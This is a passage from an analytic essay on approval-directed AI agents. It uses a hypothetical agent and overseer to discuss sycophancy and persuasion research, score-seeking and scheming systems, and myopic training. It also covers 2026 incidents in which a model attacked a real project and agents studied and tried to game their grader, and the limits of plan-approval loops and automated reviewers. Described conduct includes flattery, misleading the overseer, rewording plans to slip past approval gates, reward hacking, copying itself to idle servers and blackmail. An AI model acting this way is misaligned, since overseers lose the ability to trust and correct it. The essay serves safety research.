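Turner included approval-directed agents in his criticism, with the qualification that they search over single actions, of which there are far fewer than plans. If Arthur can only turn a heater on or off, Turner's argument gives little cause for concern. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expected a smart agent to find and exploit actions that fool its overseer. Most of the work people would want from Arthur, such as letters, code and research proposals, involves actions at least that complex.

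Shah agreed that this was an important risk but didn't think it ruled out such designs. He argued that the grader doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that this particular agent can't exploit its errors. He also asked how the mother would get her son to value hard work in the first place, since she might end up with a boy who values difficulty and enrolls in harder and harder courses while his grades fall.

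Turner thought slightly wrong values would do less damage than a slightly wrong grader. An agent that values diamonds wants to avoid mistakes about diamonds, whereas an agent that wants high grades for its diamond plans benefits from the grader's mistakes. Shah doubted the distinction was so clear. An AI looking for cheaper ways to make diamonds has to decide how many impurities a diamond can contain, and this also pushes it to stretch its concept of a diamond. They still disagreed at the end about which kind of agent would be harder to build safely.

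Turner advised against trying to evaluate every possible plan. An agent can instead choose what to think about next and leave large parts of the space of plans unexplored. This is close to Christiano's idea of having Hugh rate the steps of Arthur's search as well as its result. Turner's criticism of approval-direction doesn't really address that idea.

An overseer can also be fooled by an agent that isn't trying to fool him. One commenter on Christiano's work pointed out that an agent might be thinking about something unrelated when it happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. Training would then reinforce that line of thought, and an overseer who checked the agent's reasoning for deceit would find none.

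### Sampling from the better ordinary actions

Carey mentioned quantilization, which Jessica Taylor had developed as an alternative to taking the maximum. With this method, Arthur starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as the letters a competent clerk might write. It ranks them by predicted score, then picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

With q = 1%, Arthur picks at random from the 100 highest-rated drafts. Arthur sends the fake court order 1% of the time, and otherwise sends a letter that Hugh would score at about 0.9. The average score is 0.89, compared with 0.05 for always picking the highest-rated draft.

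The method comes with a guarantee that doesn't depend on how good Arthur's predictions are. Picking from the top fraction q can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was to begin with:

P(action, after selection) ≤ P(action, ordinarily) / q

If a clerk would send a ruinous letter once in a million times, Arthur with q = 1% will send one at most once in 10,000 times.

The drawback is that Arthur rarely does anything brilliant. A human would have had a one-in-10,000 chance of playing AlphaGo's Move 37, so a program that picked from the top 1% of human-like moves would have played it at most one time in 100. Making q smaller improves the odds of such a move but weakens the guarantee, and at q = 0.01% Arthur again sends the fake court order every time.

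Small risks also accumulate. If each letter has an independent 1% chance of being bad, the chance of sending at least one bad letter in 100 is 63%. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the ordinary actions it starts from. Clerks have written millions of payment reminders, but if Hugh wants a new kind of reactor, there is no record of ordinary designs to sample from.

### Flattery

The penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point during RLHF serves a similar purpose, but it hasn't prevented models from getting approval for answers that don't deserve it. The best-studied example is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong.

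*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarizes an earlier study in which 11 language models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more than people did, on average. When presented with a moral conflict, the models sided with the user in 48% of cases, whichever party the user was. The paper also cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which agreeing with a person's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. A model could learn this bias from the raters.

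When does optimizing for approval make this worse? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the ideal result of RLHF with a drift penalty:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here r is the reward model's score for the answer, and β sets how hard training pushes toward high scores. Suppose a user holds a false belief, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. If e^(βr) averages 3 for agreeing answers and 1 for corrections, agreement rises to

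0.2 × 3 / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 43%

Swapping the two averages reduces agreement to about 8%. Optimization therefore amplifies whichever kind of answer scores higher. If a model never agreed with the false belief before optimization, there would be no agreement to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, much as Arthur compares drafts. Generating more answers increased agreement with the user's mistake on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and reduced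 it on the others.

This is good evidence for part of Carey's objection, since searching harder for a single high-scoring answer made the results worse wherever the scores were wrong. But the error is common and fairly mild, while Carey worried about rare and catastrophic ones. Searching harder helped on most of the questions.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, because someone who holds a misconception will like to see it confirmed. If they are right, Hugh's ratings would be more prone to this bias because he both sets Arthur's tasks and judges them. Evidence from deployed products is more limited. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI attributed a decline in a model's behavior to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

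However, most sycophancy may not come from training on approval. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at each stage of training. They measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, or protected the user's self-image. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to imitate example answers, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had afterward. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In Tülu 3, it raised the rate of echoing opinions from 85% to 92% but lowered the rate of abandoning correct answers from 51% to 45%.

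The formula predicts a mixed result like this if agreement scores higher on some questions and correction scores higher on others. The three models learned directly from pairs of better and worse answers, without searching for the answer that a reward model scored highest, so this is a weak test of strong optimization. The result does suggest that switching from approval to imitation wouldn't get rid of flattery, because the examples being imitated contain it too.

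Flattery also seems to have limits as a way of winning approval. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make choices in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning, but its advice still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the advice to push these people further apart.

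A version of the chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic was 59 points more likely to raise supporting arguments. People found it less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. An agent that maximized their ratings would apparently have flattered them less. The ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend in sycophancy over time.

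These results make the everyday harm look smaller than many people feared. They are weaker evidence about an agent under strong optimization, because nobody trained either chatbot on the participants' ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users discount the flattery they have come to expect, but an agent that searched for high ratings might find kinds of flattery they don't expect.

### Persuading the overseer

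An agent can also win approval by arguing for a bad action. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The humans included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems shifted people's attitudes by about 14 percentage points compared with a control conversation. The debaters shifted attitudes 6 points less than the AI systems, although they had chosen their issues, practiced for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In a separate test, an AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

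The AI's advantage came mostly from how much information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made it write at human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied.

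This is a serious problem for an overseer who has to judge an action from Arthur's description of it. Some actions, such as submitting a research proposal or requesting funds, include the argument for their own approval. If Hugh reacts as these participants did, Arthur could get a higher score by adding claims, whether or not they were true.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested volunteers in online surveys, though, rather than overseers. The volunteers talked to an unfamiliar AI system for about 14 minutes, and nobody had asked them to check its claims or given them assistants to help. The researchers also told the AI systems to persuade, so the experiments show what such systems can do, but not whether training on approval would lead them to do it.

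When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Hugh might therefore judge better if he waited before entering a score, but this would delay training, and an action taken in the meantime might be impossible to undo.

Limiting how much Arthur can write in support of its own proposals would take fewer resources. In the experiments, a similar limit removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters. Hugh would lose some true and useful information along with the padding, so he would need a way to ask for more.

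## What a system trained on approval learns to pursue

An agent that follows Christiano's rule can still go wrong when Hugh misjudges an action or Arthur mispredicts him. But a trained system might not be following the rule at all. Training on approval reinforces whatever behavior scores well, and at least three kinds of system could produce that behavior:

- An approval-directed agent does what it predicts Hugh would approve of.
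- A score-seeker wants a high number on record. It cares about Hugh's opinion only because his opinion usually sets the number.
- A schemer wants something else, such as control of more computers. It earns approval because people keep and trust systems they rate well.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew a similar distinction in a 2023 report on scheming. "Training saints" pursue the goal that training rewards, "reward-on-the-episode seekers" pursue the reward itself, and schemers perform well in training to gain power later. He found schemers the scariest but thought all three could be dangerous. A reward seeker may try to seize control of the reward process, and a training saint can be misaligned if its designers specified the wrong goal.

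Suppose Arthur looks after a company's computers and Hugh scores Arthur's work every evening. Whichever of the three systems Arthur is, for a year it would fix the same faults, write the same honest reports and earn the same scores. Then Arthur finds a forgotten password that gives access to both the database of scores and a room of idle servers. It is confident that nobody would find out if it used the password.

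| System | What it does with the password | What would change its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed agent | Reports it, because an informed Hugh would rate that highest | A different judgment from Hugh |
| Score-seeker | Raises its own scores | News that Hugh has stopped keeping scores |
| Schemer that wants computing power | Copies itself onto the idle servers | A suspicion that Hugh planted the password |

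If the schemer suspects a trap, it reports the password too, and Hugh can't tell it from an approval-directed agent. He would need a test that the schemer mistakes for a real opportunity.

### Why good scores don't settle the matter

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. A schemer has to work out each time that good scores will serve its real aim, but an approval-directed agent, like a reward-seeker, doesn't. If training favors simplicity, this counts somewhat against schemers, but it gives no reason to expect a reward-seeker rather than an approval-directed agent.

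Varied training may also affect what a system learns to pursue. In the toy mathematical model of *Physics of RL*, more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough diversity makes it dominant by the end of training even if it starts out rare. This makes sense because thinking about the score helps with every task, unlike a trick that only helps with checking invoices. But asking what Hugh would think also helps with every task, so diversity doesn't obviously favor score-seeking over approval-direction.

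Training can favor one of these systems over the other when the recorded score is wrong. Suppose that in 2 of every 100 tasks, a misleading report earns 1 and an honest one earns 0.6, and that the two systems otherwise score the same. The score-seeker's average is then higher by 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008, a small advantage that training can act on many thousands of times.

Even then, Arthur wouldn't necessarily become a score-seeker. It could instead keep the same motive but wrongly conclude that Hugh likes that sort of report. The scores don't determine which of these happens.

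### Short-sighted training and far-sighted thinking

An agent given myopic training may still make plans for the future that could conflict with Hugh's. The training does not guarantee myopic cognition, which means deciding without aiming at long-term consequences.

A far-sighted overseer rewards far-sighted planning, even when the agent is trained to maximize only its immediate reward (γ = 0). Suppose the overseer, Hugh, rates chess moves with the help of a program that looks ten moves ahead. The agent, Arthur, gets one score per move and no credit for winning, but it will predict those scores better if it also looks ten moves ahead.

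Ngo made this argument in 2020, alongside his formula for turning approval scores into rewards, and Shah agreed with it. Shah thought myopic training wasn't particularly likely to produce myopic cognition in a generally intelligent system, and he didn't regard such cognition as a major benefit of the method. He was defending the behavior that approval-based training rewards, which is separate from how the agent thinks.

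A system can plan ahead without wanting a particular future. A weather forecaster predicts where a storm will go without trying to steer it, and Arthur might work out where a move leads only to predict how Hugh will score it. But once a system can plan toward a win, only its motive has to change for it to start pursuing the win for its own sake, and its moves in training could look the same either way.

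Ngo complained that nobody had specified "myopic thinking" very well. Hubinger offered a partial definition, in which an agent thinks myopically if its goal concerns only its output, not the output's effects on the world. By that definition, a chess player is myopic if it wants to name the move Hugh would rate highest, no matter how far ahead it calculates, but not if it wants to win.

Ngo also argued that far-sighted plans against the overseer could survive myopic training. He imagined an AI that writes bestselling novels one paragraph at a time, so that no single paragraph is long enough to manipulate anyone. The AI plans a good novel with a lot of pro-AI propaganda in it. To score the opening paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. This exposes him to the propaganda, which sways him slightly, and he gives the opening a slightly higher score. Training then reinforces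 the AI's habit of planning to manipulate him.

Ngo argued that making the forecast too vague to reproduce the propaganda usually wouldn't help, because it would then be too vague to train a capable agent. For example, an overseer who wants a rocket has to see months in advance why it needs a certain kind of bolt. Ngo thought engineering plans depend on exact details even more than persuasive ones do.

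The MONA experiments support both sides to some extent. Hacking returned when the researchers computed approval by playing out the next step, much as Ngo would expect, but rougher forecasts were enough to teach the agents their short tasks without hacking. Nobody has shown that rough forecasts would be enough for a project like a rocket.

### Whether imitation is different

Hubinger thought Ngo's novel-writing example did not work as an argument against imitative amplification, because that method trains the model only to match the overseer's own answer. A paragraph of propaganda would not score better for being persuasive, since the training score measures only how closely it matches what the overseer wrote.

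He compared this to a counterfactual oracle, a question-answering machine that is scored only when nobody reads its answer, so it can't raise its score by influencing readers. The comparison doesn't hold for an overseer who gives approval, because the overseer has to look at the answer. Ngo called this a reasonable point, although he didn't expect imitative amplification to compete with other methods.

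Critics weren't sure that imitation would produce a different kind of mind. If the overseer pursues a goal X, a good imitator will probably copy much of the overseer's thinking about X. One participant asked what would make training favor a model that tries to match the overseer over one that pursues X directly. Demski saw no significant difference between training an agent to be far-sighted and training it to imitate a far-sighted agent.

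Hubinger agreed that the training could be equivalent but insisted that the resulting models could differ internally. An imitator will copy an overseer's odd habit, for example, while a model that only pursues the same goal as the overseer won't. He also distinguished between matching the overseer on the current question and keeping the total error low over many questions. A model with the second aim might give simpler answers now to make later targets easier to match. This could work in amplification because the overseer consults the model, so simpler answers may lead to simpler targets.

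The overseer's odd habits make imitation training somewhat better at penalizing a model that merely shares the overseer's goal, since that model loses points wherever the overseer is quirky. They don't help against a schemer, which can copy the quirks deliberately. Hubinger cared much more about myopic cognition than about myopic training. He hoped myopic cognition would prevent deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to protect a different goal, and he thought far-sighted training might also produce myopic cognition.

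### Making the inner steps approval-directed

Christiano anticipated a related worry in 2014. The agent, Arthur, has to predict how its overseer, Hugh, would rate its actions, and predicting well could itself become a goal. Arthur might run a calculation because it expects the result to improve its predictions. It would then be pursuing a goal internally, even though its behavior looks approval-directed.

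Christiano's answer was again to use approval-direction inside the agent, so that Arthur would run the calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly. He argued that if Hugh's judgments are coherent, steps Hugh rates highly will together produce behavior Hugh approves of, just as steps chosen to maximize some quantity together maximize it.

He gave a small example from his own programming, a function that used a crude rule to choose between two methods at each stage of a calculation. He could instead have labeled some cases with the method he wanted and trained a model to predict his choice. The model could also have been used to decide when the program should ask him. He saw data as the obstacle for larger systems, because records of what leads to what are far more common than records of what a user approves of.

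Arthur can't choose every internal operation by asking whether Hugh would approve. A program moves a number from one part of memory to another because that is its next instruction. If Arthur first had to check whether Hugh would approve, the check would require moving more numbers, and each of those moves would need its own check. If each check took 1,000 operations, one operation would require 1,000 more, then a million, then a billion, and Arthur would never act.

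Christiano accepted this and pointed out that goal-directed agents have the same limit. A chess program doesn't calculate whether moving each number in memory will help it win. In both designs, the lowest-level operations follow fixed instructions or simple rules of thumb that somebody chose, or training produced, because they tend to work.

That is a fair answer to the regress, but it doesn't cover the many learned steps in a modern neural network that are too small for Hugh to rate and too complicated for anyone to have written by hand. In his later post on abstract approval-direction, Christiano considered two standards for such steps. Each step could do what Hugh would approve of that step doing, or it could do whatever makes the whole system's final action score well. He preferred the first standard, but recognized that training methods may be too crude to achieve it and could end up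 applying the second.

He wasn't very worried by this, because a faulty part would usually lead to actions that score badly, and the system could correct it. To cause serious trouble, an internal goal would have to cause something irreversible while Arthur was still deciding on a single action. The best example he could think of, which he didn't take very seriously, was blackmail against the part of Arthur that manages its memory. Someone might run many copies of that part in settings that reward forgetting, and so pressure it into forgetting a crucial fact.

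His reassurance applies to parts that make the final action worse. Training would not correct a part that has its own aim but keeps the final scores high, and this is how a schemer behaves.

### What a search can and can't select

Christiano's more serious concession was that designers who treat candidate agents as black boxes and keep the ones that behave intelligently will have only crude control over how that intelligence is used. He thought such a search might produce an agent with some goal, but would struggle to produce an approval-directed agent or one with the particular goal its designers wanted.

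In 2014 Christiano thought it unlikely that people would build a whole agent by training. Training a neural network is now the standard way to build one. Engineers can see every number inside the network, but they mostly can't tell what goal it pursues. By 2018 Christiano had come to think that such training can produce an approval-directed agent. Even if it can, it could also produce a score-seeker or a schemer, and all three can earn the same scores.

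### Stability that comes from Hugh

A goal-directed agent that pursues X avoids any change that would make it pursue Y instead, but an approval-directed agent has no built-in reason to resist such changes. Christiano claimed that it inherits its stability, or lack of it, from the overseer. If someone offers to convert Arthur, an approval-directed agent, into a profit-maximizing machine, Arthur accepts or refuses according to how his overseer, Hugh, would rate accepting.

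Christiano saw this as an advantage. Hugh, the overseer, will learn things and change his mind, but in Christiano's account his values are stable. Arthur, the agent, will want Hugh to be wiser and better informed if Hugh wants that for himself.

The main danger is that Hugh approves a change he can't undo. He can recover from wrongly approving a bad report by rating the next one properly, but if he wrongly approves the conversion to a profit maximizer, his later ratings no longer control anything. If he has an independent one-in-200 chance of making that mistake each time such a change is proposed, the chance that he makes it at least once in 100 proposals is about 39%. Hugh can reduce the danger by deciding, while he is thinking clearly, to give very low ratings to any change that would weaken his control.

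The inheritance also works only if Arthur really is approval-directed. A score-seeker would accept a redesign that raised its scores, and a schemer would resist any redesign that threatened its aim, whatever Hugh thought.

### The dispute over scheming

Farquhar and colleagues conceded that a model trained with MONA might still pursue hacks that its training never rewarded, because of the character it has learned. Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing before approval training, and that writing describes many clever ways to cheat.

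Byrnes (2025) made a much stronger prediction in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, arguing that all "behaviorist" rewards will eventually produce schemers. He calls a reward behaviorist if it depends only on what an outsider can observe of the agent's behavior and the state of the world, and he argued that almost every reward in use fits this definition. He mostly had in mind future AI that learns as the brain does, but thought the argument would also apply to language models if most of their ability came from reinforcement learning.

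Byrnes's argument starts from the fact that a learner can't tell a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying. An AI learns to follow rules partly by breaking them, and no overseer catches every violation. Training therefore reinforces "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" consistently but "follow the rules" only inconsistently, so he expects the AI to learn the first rule. He doesn't think the AI will learn the honest rule just because it is simpler, since a game-playing program can easily learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost turns blue.

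He also does not think traps would teach honesty. A prisoner who has been harshly punished for several escape attempts will still leave if a riot kills the guards and the gate is open. The prisoner has learned which attempts fail. Similarly, an AI that falls for a planted opportunity may become better at spotting such traps.

Byrnes then explains why an AI that learned to hide small violations would want to do something as drastic as releasing a secret copy of itself onto the internet. He suggests that the copy would help with almost any aim. If the AI wants to write an excellent scientific paper, the copy could run experiments and hire ghostwriters. If it wants a high score, the copy could blackmail the laboratory's staff.

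Byrnes rejected MONA mainly because he thought it would make AI too weak, and only secondarily because an AI trained for short-term aims might acquire long-term ones by accident. Shah, a co-author of MONA, shared the second worry, but said that if it was Byrnes's main argument, he should conclude that scheming might happen, not that it was inevitable. Byrnes agreed and edited his post to make clearer that this worry was secondary. Shah also pointed out that training rewards an agent for results within a limited period, which was still short. The agent should therefore have reason to gather power secretly only if doing so pays off within that period.

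Byrnes answered that people's plans aren't tied to the length of their past rewards. His ten-year-old son, for example, had a 30-year career plan. Carlsmith had raised a similar possibility, that a model given five minutes to solve a math problem might still care about the solution after the five minutes were up. But Carlsmith noted that training doesn't directly push a model to care about what happens afterward, and penalizes the model if doing so reduces its reward in the meantime.

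Byrnes had also objected that AI assistants helping the overseer catch cheating wouldn't be perfect. Shah replied that they only had to be good enough that the agent couldn't exploit them systematically, and he accused Byrnes of assuming flawless attackers and flawed defenders. Byrnes said he was making a narrower claim, and gave the example of a child who enjoys climbing a play structure and may sincerely want to go to outer space. The child's parents can easily stop him from going, but they would find it hard to stop him wanting to. After the exchange, Byrnes toned down parts of the post.

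The child's wish shows that a desire can extend far beyond the rewards that formed it, but not that this usually happens, so "doomed" seems too strong for an argument that rests on such examples. MONA also shortens Shah's period to a single step, so an action that prepares for an escape is reinforced only if it looks useful to Hugh at that step. Another commenter expected companies to lengthen the training period instead, to perhaps one to ten years, because valuable work often can't be split into short pieces.

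Hugh's approval is a behaviorist reward if he rates only what Arthur does, but not if he can also see and rate Arthur's thoughts, as Christiano's internal version requires. Byrnes places his hopes in non-behaviorist rewards, and thinks human pride depends on something similar. A reader objected that a clever agent could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity just as it learned to fake good conduct. Byrnes partly agreed, since his argument against behaviorist rewards clearly also applies to some rewards that depend on the agent's internal state.

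### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, saw a related problem when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test of hacking ability. The project's maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's usual cyber safeguards were turned off, and it took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

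In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, it said an attack would harm real people. Six of the seven models they compared, including Mythos 5, showed this gap, though it was less widespread when they asked only whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 also tended to convince itself, on weak grounds, that its targets were simulated. The investigators suspected that its safety training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't examine how Anthropic had trained it.

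Nobody built Mythos 5 to be approval-directed, so its conduct isn't a test of the design, but it does weaken Christiano's expectation that even a crude model of Hugh would rule out terrible actions. These models could apparently recognize the harm but didn't reliably act on that knowledge. Every time it acts, an approval-directed agent has to use its prediction of what Hugh would approve of. Hugh can't confirm that it does so by asking it for that prediction, because a score-seeker or a schemer could also answer correctly.

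Its behavior under test is better evidence, but models increasingly detect tests. Järviniemi and colleagues thought a newer Claude model's better behavior might be partly due to its awareness that someone could be evaluating its alignment. That resembles the schemer who suspects that Hugh planted the password, although a model can behave better under observation without a hidden aim.

The attack on Hugging Face in the same month looks more like score-seeking. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They concluded that the actions of OpenAI's agents seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, and less at stealing its answers. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had accidentally been given impossible tasks.

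The incident is an imperfect example of score-seeking, because some agents risked their own scores on experiments to gather information for the others, which a system that wanted only its own high score wouldn't do. OpenAI also hadn't built these agents to be approval-directed, so the incident can't show how often approval training would produce score-seekers. It does show that capable agents can put great effort into studying whatever grades them.

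A system that sought high ratings for their own sake would study Hugh, the overseer who gives them. An approval-directed agent also has to study Hugh, so curiosity about his standards wouldn't reveal a system's motive. An effort to hide things from him would be a better sign that it was after the ratings. Wijk and colleagues report that agents researched ways to alter the records of their own work because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers.

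## Plans approved one cycle at a time

Good scores don't reveal Arthur's motive, but Hugh can look at Arthur's plans before Arthur carries them out. The AI agents that companies now sell work in a loop that allows this. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes the loop with the example of a user who wants to claim the cost of a business trip. With Hugh as the user and Arthur as the agent, one cycle might go like this:

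1. Arthur proposes a plan, which is to read each receipt, find the amount and vendor, choose a category and submit the claim.
2. Hugh judges the plan. He can approve it, change it or refuse it.
3. Arthur executes the plan.
4. Arthur observes the result. The company's system has flagged a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, and Arthur doesn't know what the limit is.
5. Arthur replans. It proposes to look up the company's expense policy before trying again, and Hugh judges this new plan.

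Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before each action. In Plan Mode, it instead asks the user to approve the whole plan once before it starts, and the user can still interrupt later. Anthropic says users tend to care most about judging the overall strategy.

Two very different agents could run this loop, because the loop doesn't determine what Arthur is looking for when it writes a plan.

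### Approval as the objective and approval as a gate

Arthur might look for the plan Hugh would rate highest. Or it might want some result, and need Hugh's permission to go after it. If a is now a whole plan and t is the lowest score that Hugh lets through, the two rules are:

Approval as the objective: a = argmax E[A(s,a)]

Approval as a gate: a = argmax E[U(outcome)], among plans with A(s,a) ≥ t

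Suppose Hugh asks Arthur to collect $100,000 that customers owe him, and refuses any plan he scores below 0.5. Arthur has thought of three plans:

| Plan | Money collected | Hugh's score |
|---|---|---|
| Phone late customers and offer installments | $60,000 | 0.9 |
| Threaten late customers with court every day | $80,000 | 0.6 |
| Charge customers' saved cards without asking | $95,000 | 0.1 |

An approval-directed Arthur phones the customers because Hugh prefers phone calls to threats. That preference has no effect on what a gated Arthur chooses if it wants to collect as much as possible. The gate keeps it from charging the cards, so it threatens the customers instead.

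If Hugh raised t to 0.7, the gated Arthur would phone too. With t set at the best score available, the two rules agree except when there are ties. But Hugh would have to know that score, and a permission prompt usually shows him one plan to approve or reject. Some systems also let users edit a plan, an option that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists alongside approving and rejecting. Hugh could then replace the threats with phone calls.

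The two rules also respond differently to Hugh's mistakes. Suppose Arthur describes the third plan as "settle outstanding balances using saved payment methods," which misleads Hugh into scoring it 0.55. The gated Arthur can now charge the cards. The approval-directed Arthur still phones, because 0.55 is well below 0.9.

A very large error in Hugh's scoring can do more harm under the approval objective than under the gate. If Hugh would wrongly score some terrible plan 0.97, an approval-directed Arthur picks it, as it picked the letter with the fake court order. A gated Arthur picks that plan only if it also collects the most money. The gate is more vulnerable to moderate errors that lift a profitable plan over the threshold.

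The gated Arthur loses something when Hugh refuses a plan, so it has a reason to reword the plan, split it up or find a route that needs no permission. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI describe this pressure in their coding agent, Codex. They write that OpenAI optimizes the main agent to complete the user's task, which pushes it to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. An approval-directed Arthur, by contrast, has no reason to pursue a plan once it learns that Hugh dislikes it.

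### What separates one cycle from the next

Judging plans one cycle at a time helps most if Arthur gains nothing now by making a later approval easier to get. That depends partly on what Hugh's score covers.

If Hugh scores only the next step, he may approve it without seeing where it leads. Scoring the whole remaining plan lets him see where it ends up, but he may miss one bad step.

The rest of a plan also depends on what Arthur has already done. Suppose Hugh would rate keeping his old billing software 0.6 and moving to a new program 0.3. Arthur suggests canceling the old license to save money, and Hugh agrees without thinking about how he'll send bills. A month later, his only options are to move to the new program or send no bills, so he rates moving 0.8. A gated Arthur that wanted the new program had a reason to arrange this, but an approval-directed Arthur didn't, because it ignores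 next month's 0.8 when it chooses today's action. It might still cause the same trouble by accident if Hugh rated the cancellation highly.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies how people judge a step that is dangerous because of earlier steps. In its example, a user asks an agent to check some invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. The agent follows instructions hidden in a vendor's note and copies the full invoice data into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

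In one experiment, 80 volunteers judged 960 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. With a short description of the next action, people approved 55.0% of the bad requests. Adding the exact action, the original instructions and a full log cut this to 32.5%. A display that stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the new one cut it to 24.2%, though the drop from 32.5% could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 bad requests with each of the two fuller displays, even though all the facts were on the screen.

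Arthur's notes can also carry a hidden signal into a later cycle, like the slanted loan summaries in the MONA experiments. Wiping the notes would prevent this, but Hugh needs a record of what happened, preferably one that Arthur didn't write. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the agent's actions directly and tracks which files each file was made from.

Remembering past permission is riskier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. In a test on 52 real actions where the agent had overstepped, the reviewer missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared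 history. A safer loop would carry the facts forward but make Arthur ask for permission again.

### Scoring a plan after seeing how it went

Hugh will normally know how last week's plan turned out when he judges this week's. That does no harm by itself if he has already fixed last week's score, but waiting for a plan's results before scoring it is a problem.

Shah suggested this kind of waiting in his debate with Ngo. People could let the agent finish a series of actions, look at the consequences, and then give each action its own approval score. Ngo called this "semi-myopia." Training would still reinforce each action only by its own score, but that score would reflect what happened.

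Suppose Hugh wants to know whether customers like his new shop. Arthur picks the customers to survey, then writes the questions, then writes up the answers. It can do this honestly, or it can pick loyal regulars, ask leading questions and report that everyone loves the shop.

| | Hugh's score for each step when Arthur proposes it | Hugh's score for each step after he reads the report |
|---|---|---|
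| Honest survey | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Slanted survey | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If Hugh scores each step in advance, the honest survey scores higher every time, even though the worst he sees in the slanted one is a slightly odd choice of customers. If he waits until he has read the glowing report, it pleases him and he gives all three slanted steps 0.9. His scores then pass credit from the report back to the earlier steps, even though the training algorithm doesn't.

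Ngo argued against Shah that if a series of actions tricks the overseer into thinking the final situation is wonderful, the overseer will reward the whole series, and the agent will learn the same manipulation that ordinary training would teach it. Shah agreed that someone worried about manipulation over N actions shouldn't let N actions go by before judging them. He had mainly been thinking of other failures, like the boat that went in circles.

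Farquhar and colleagues found the same weakness: hacking returned when they let simulated outcomes affect the approval score. Heath points out that it is still an open problem how much a score can safely depend on outcomes. Ngo still thought semi-myopia was worth exploring, because it reduces the handicap of having to predict everything. Semi-myopia seems most defensible where results are hard to fake. For example, Hugh can safely wait to see whether a payment arrives in his bank account if Arthur can't alter the bank's records.

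### Whether approved steps can add up to something dangerous

Even if Hugh scores every step in advance, he could approve a series of steps that together do something terrible. Turner doubted this was likely. He compared two agents. The first maximizes an imperfectly defined reward for "Turner has a fun day." The second takes the actions Turner approves of, and he approves of them because he expects them to lead to a fun adventure. He thought the first would take over the world. He thought the second would probably protect itself a little, since he wouldn't approve of actions that broke it, but that it would seize power only if many nearly independent approvals all favored steps toward doing so.

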